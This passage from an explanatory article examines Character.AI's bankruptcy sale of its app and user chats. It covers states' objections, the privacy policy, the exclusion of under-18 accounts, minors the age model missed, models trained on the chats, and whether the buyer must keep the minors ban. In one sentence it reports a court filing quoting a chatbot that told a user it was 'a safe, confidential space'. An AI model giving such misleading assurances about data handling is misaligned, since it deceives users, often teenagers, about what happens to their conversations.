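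In late November a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the deal. They argued that its terms would let the buyer ignore requests to delete data, and resell the chats or pass them to a related company without telling users or the court. They also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it hadn't given the court. They asked Shannon to reject the terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs a $350,000 fee if it was outbid, and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the states also objected to Disney's licence.

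Much of the legal argument is about Character.AI's privacy policy, because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's policy would forbid it. The states quote a line telling users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company says its policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Both could be right about the wording, since a company can promise not to sell data day to day and still reserve the right to transfer it with the whole business. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

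Few 14-year-olds will have read the policy. They were more likely to ask the chatbot, and the US Trustee's filing quotes one that told a user it was "a safe, confidential space". Such a reply is a fair guide to what a teenager thought was happening to the conversation, even though it isn't company policy.

On 27 October the US Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect people's data. Shannon didn't insist on one at first, but the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general says the court ordered the appointment after the states' warning. Thomson can only advise, and she had 13 days before the auction and 19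 before the hearing, which isn't long for an archive of this size.

### What the company promised about under-18 accounts

When it announced the auction result, Character.AI responded to the criticism by saying that it was not selling user data "to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs was buying the app to run it, and that users' information would move with the app so they could keep their accounts, characters and chats. It also promised that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, will be transferred", a commitment that was not in the terms the states had attacked.

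The promise meets one of the states' main demands for most of the minors the company knows about, if the court's order includes it. The next day, The News International still reported that the transfer included more than 2 million minors' accounts, but the report seems to repeat the states' objection to the earlier terms. The company's description of its own deal is more likely to be correct.

A buyer who intended to run the app would have good reason to keep its users' chats. An adult who has spent a year on a story would be upset to find it gone, and the app would be worth much less without its users' histories. But nothing in the November contract prevented such a buyer from selling the chats later.

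The argument also covers only people who still use the app. According to another of the company's court filings, cited by Rijo, it has about 163 million current and past users. Only 12 million use the app in a given month, so more than 90 percent have probably stopped or visit only rarely. Someone who tried a character for a week in 2023 gains nothing when a new owner receives the transcript. The company could delete such accounts, or write to the users and transfer an account only if its user asks to keep it.

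If teenagers' accounts don't transfer, as promised, they will presumably lose their old chats and Stories when the sale closes, unless the new owner lets them register again. A teenager who wants to keep a conversation should download it before 31 December. The company told users in October that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and both are worth doing while its staff can still handle the requests.

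The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the minors' data that stays with the bankrupt company, which would have no app, little money and few staff to keep the data secure. Deleting everything would be the simplest protection, but Kentucky is still suing over harm to children and may need some of the chats as evidence. The court could have an independent custodian hold a sealed copy until the litigation ends and then destroy it.

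### Missed minors and users who have turned 18

Many of the children's chats are in accounts that the company would not count as under-18. Some belong to minors whom the age estimation model missed, of whom there were 200,000 in the worked example. The archive could contain many more such accounts, because the model may never have assessed people who abandoned the app before the ban. Unless the company has since run the model on old accounts, someone who was 13 in 2023 and claimed to be 20 is still an adult in its records, and their chats will go to Smirks and Pangs.

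Some of the unidentified minors were probably under 13. US law bars companies from sharing such children's personal information without a parent's verified permission. Character.AI's minimum age was 13, so these children had to lie about their age to sign up, and the company probably never asked their parents. A rule against transferring their data protects them only if someone can identify which data is theirs.

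Users who told the truth about their age and have since turned 18 are a separate problem. The announcement refers to "under-18 users", which most naturally means people under 18 now. Someone who signed up at 15 in 2023 is an adult today, so everything they wrote at 15 would move with the account. The states' filing has better wording because, as Hong quotes it, it covers chats that "were created when they were minors", whatever the user's age at the sale.

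The count of 2.1 million accounts appears to date from March 2025, 21 months before the planned closing. If the owners' ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 35 percent of them will have turned 18 by the closing, so the difference would affect roughly 735,000 accounts. The real number is probably higher, since some of the accounts were already two years old in March 2025 and teenagers on the app may well have been older than an even spread implies.

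The company could easily close this gap by holding back whatever these users wrote before turning 18, since it has their birthdates and the date of every message. Some 19-year-olds would be annoyed to lose the start of a long story, but the company could transfer it if they asked.

Minors the company hasn't identified are much harder to protect this way. The company could run its age model over every account at a strict setting and keep the chats of anyone it flags out of the sale. In the worked example, 2.7 million adults would then have to send a selfie or lose their history, and the model would still miss 60,000 minors.

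A rule about how the buyer may use old chats would work better, because it wouldn't depend on anyone's age. Shannon could forbid Smirks and Pangs from selling the chats, using them to target advertisements or training models on them unless the user gives new consent. Users could still continue their old chats, and minors the company failed to identify would get the same protection as everyone else. The rule would make the data less valuable to the buyer, but that should matter little if Smirks and Pangs wants the chats only so that users can continue them.

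### The models trained on the chats

Character.AI used people's conversations to adjust its models, which are part of the sale, so withholding a chat would not undo any effect it had on them. Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale, argues that deleting minors' chats would not prove that the models retained nothing from them, since people can sometimes recover personal details from a model trained on such data. He adds that nobody outside the company knows whether Setzer's chats are still in the data or were used to train a model.

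The risk that a stranger could extract a particular teenager's confession from a model is probably small, and much smaller than the risk from a leaked archive. Jones's other point is harder to answer. If the company had no right to use these conversations, it would still profit from them by selling a model it made with them, even if the sale excluded the transcripts.

The states have asked the court to also exclude models trained on the sensitive data. They cite cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models. In 2022 it required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to delete data they had collected from children under 13 and any algorithms they had built with it. It had earlier ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete models based on users' faces. Neither case involved a bankruptcy sale, and most of Character.AI's minors were supposed to be older than the children covered by the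 Kurbo order. The cases show that an American regulator can order this remedy, but Shannon would have to decide whether it fits here.

Destroying the models might also end the sale, and then creditors would get less and the app might close. Each month of a pause would cost $8–9 million, about a third of the cash that Smirks and Pangs has offered.

This may be possible to do more slowly. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman could use those records to identify the models trained on minors' chats. If a model came from another developer, the new owner could adapt the original version again without those chats. Shannon could set a deadline for this after the sale.

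### Whether a new owner must keep the ban

Smirks and Pangs has no obligation yet to keep minors out of open-ended chat. Character.AI adopted the ban voluntarily, and the contract signed in November didn't require the buyer to continue it. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but users couldn't enforce that commitment, and it doesn't mention the ban.

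The states argue that the app can't be sold without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. Even if Shannon agrees, the ban might not survive, because the main state laws let minors use companion chatbots under restrictions. He could make the ban an explicit condition of the sale. But under the November contract, the court's order must not impose duties that the buyer hasn't accepted, so Smirks and Pangs could walk away. That would be surprising given what the company has just said on its behalf, and Immersive Holdings would be waiting to take its place.

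Reopening chat to minors would not be very attractive to the buyer anyway. On the rough figures above, the average user costs slightly more in computing than they bring in. The protection the buyer wants against old claims wouldn't cover children harmed after the sale. Oregon's rule against simulating romantic interest in minors takes effect the day after the expected closing, so a new owner that let minors there chat would immediately have to police every character's replies to them.

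An owner thinking further ahead might see it differently, since a 15-year-old who likes the app could be a subscriber at 20. But an owner neglecting the age check seems a bigger danger than one openly readmitting teenagers. The check needs people to maintain it, and Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré. The only employee the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to take on was the company's top lawyer.
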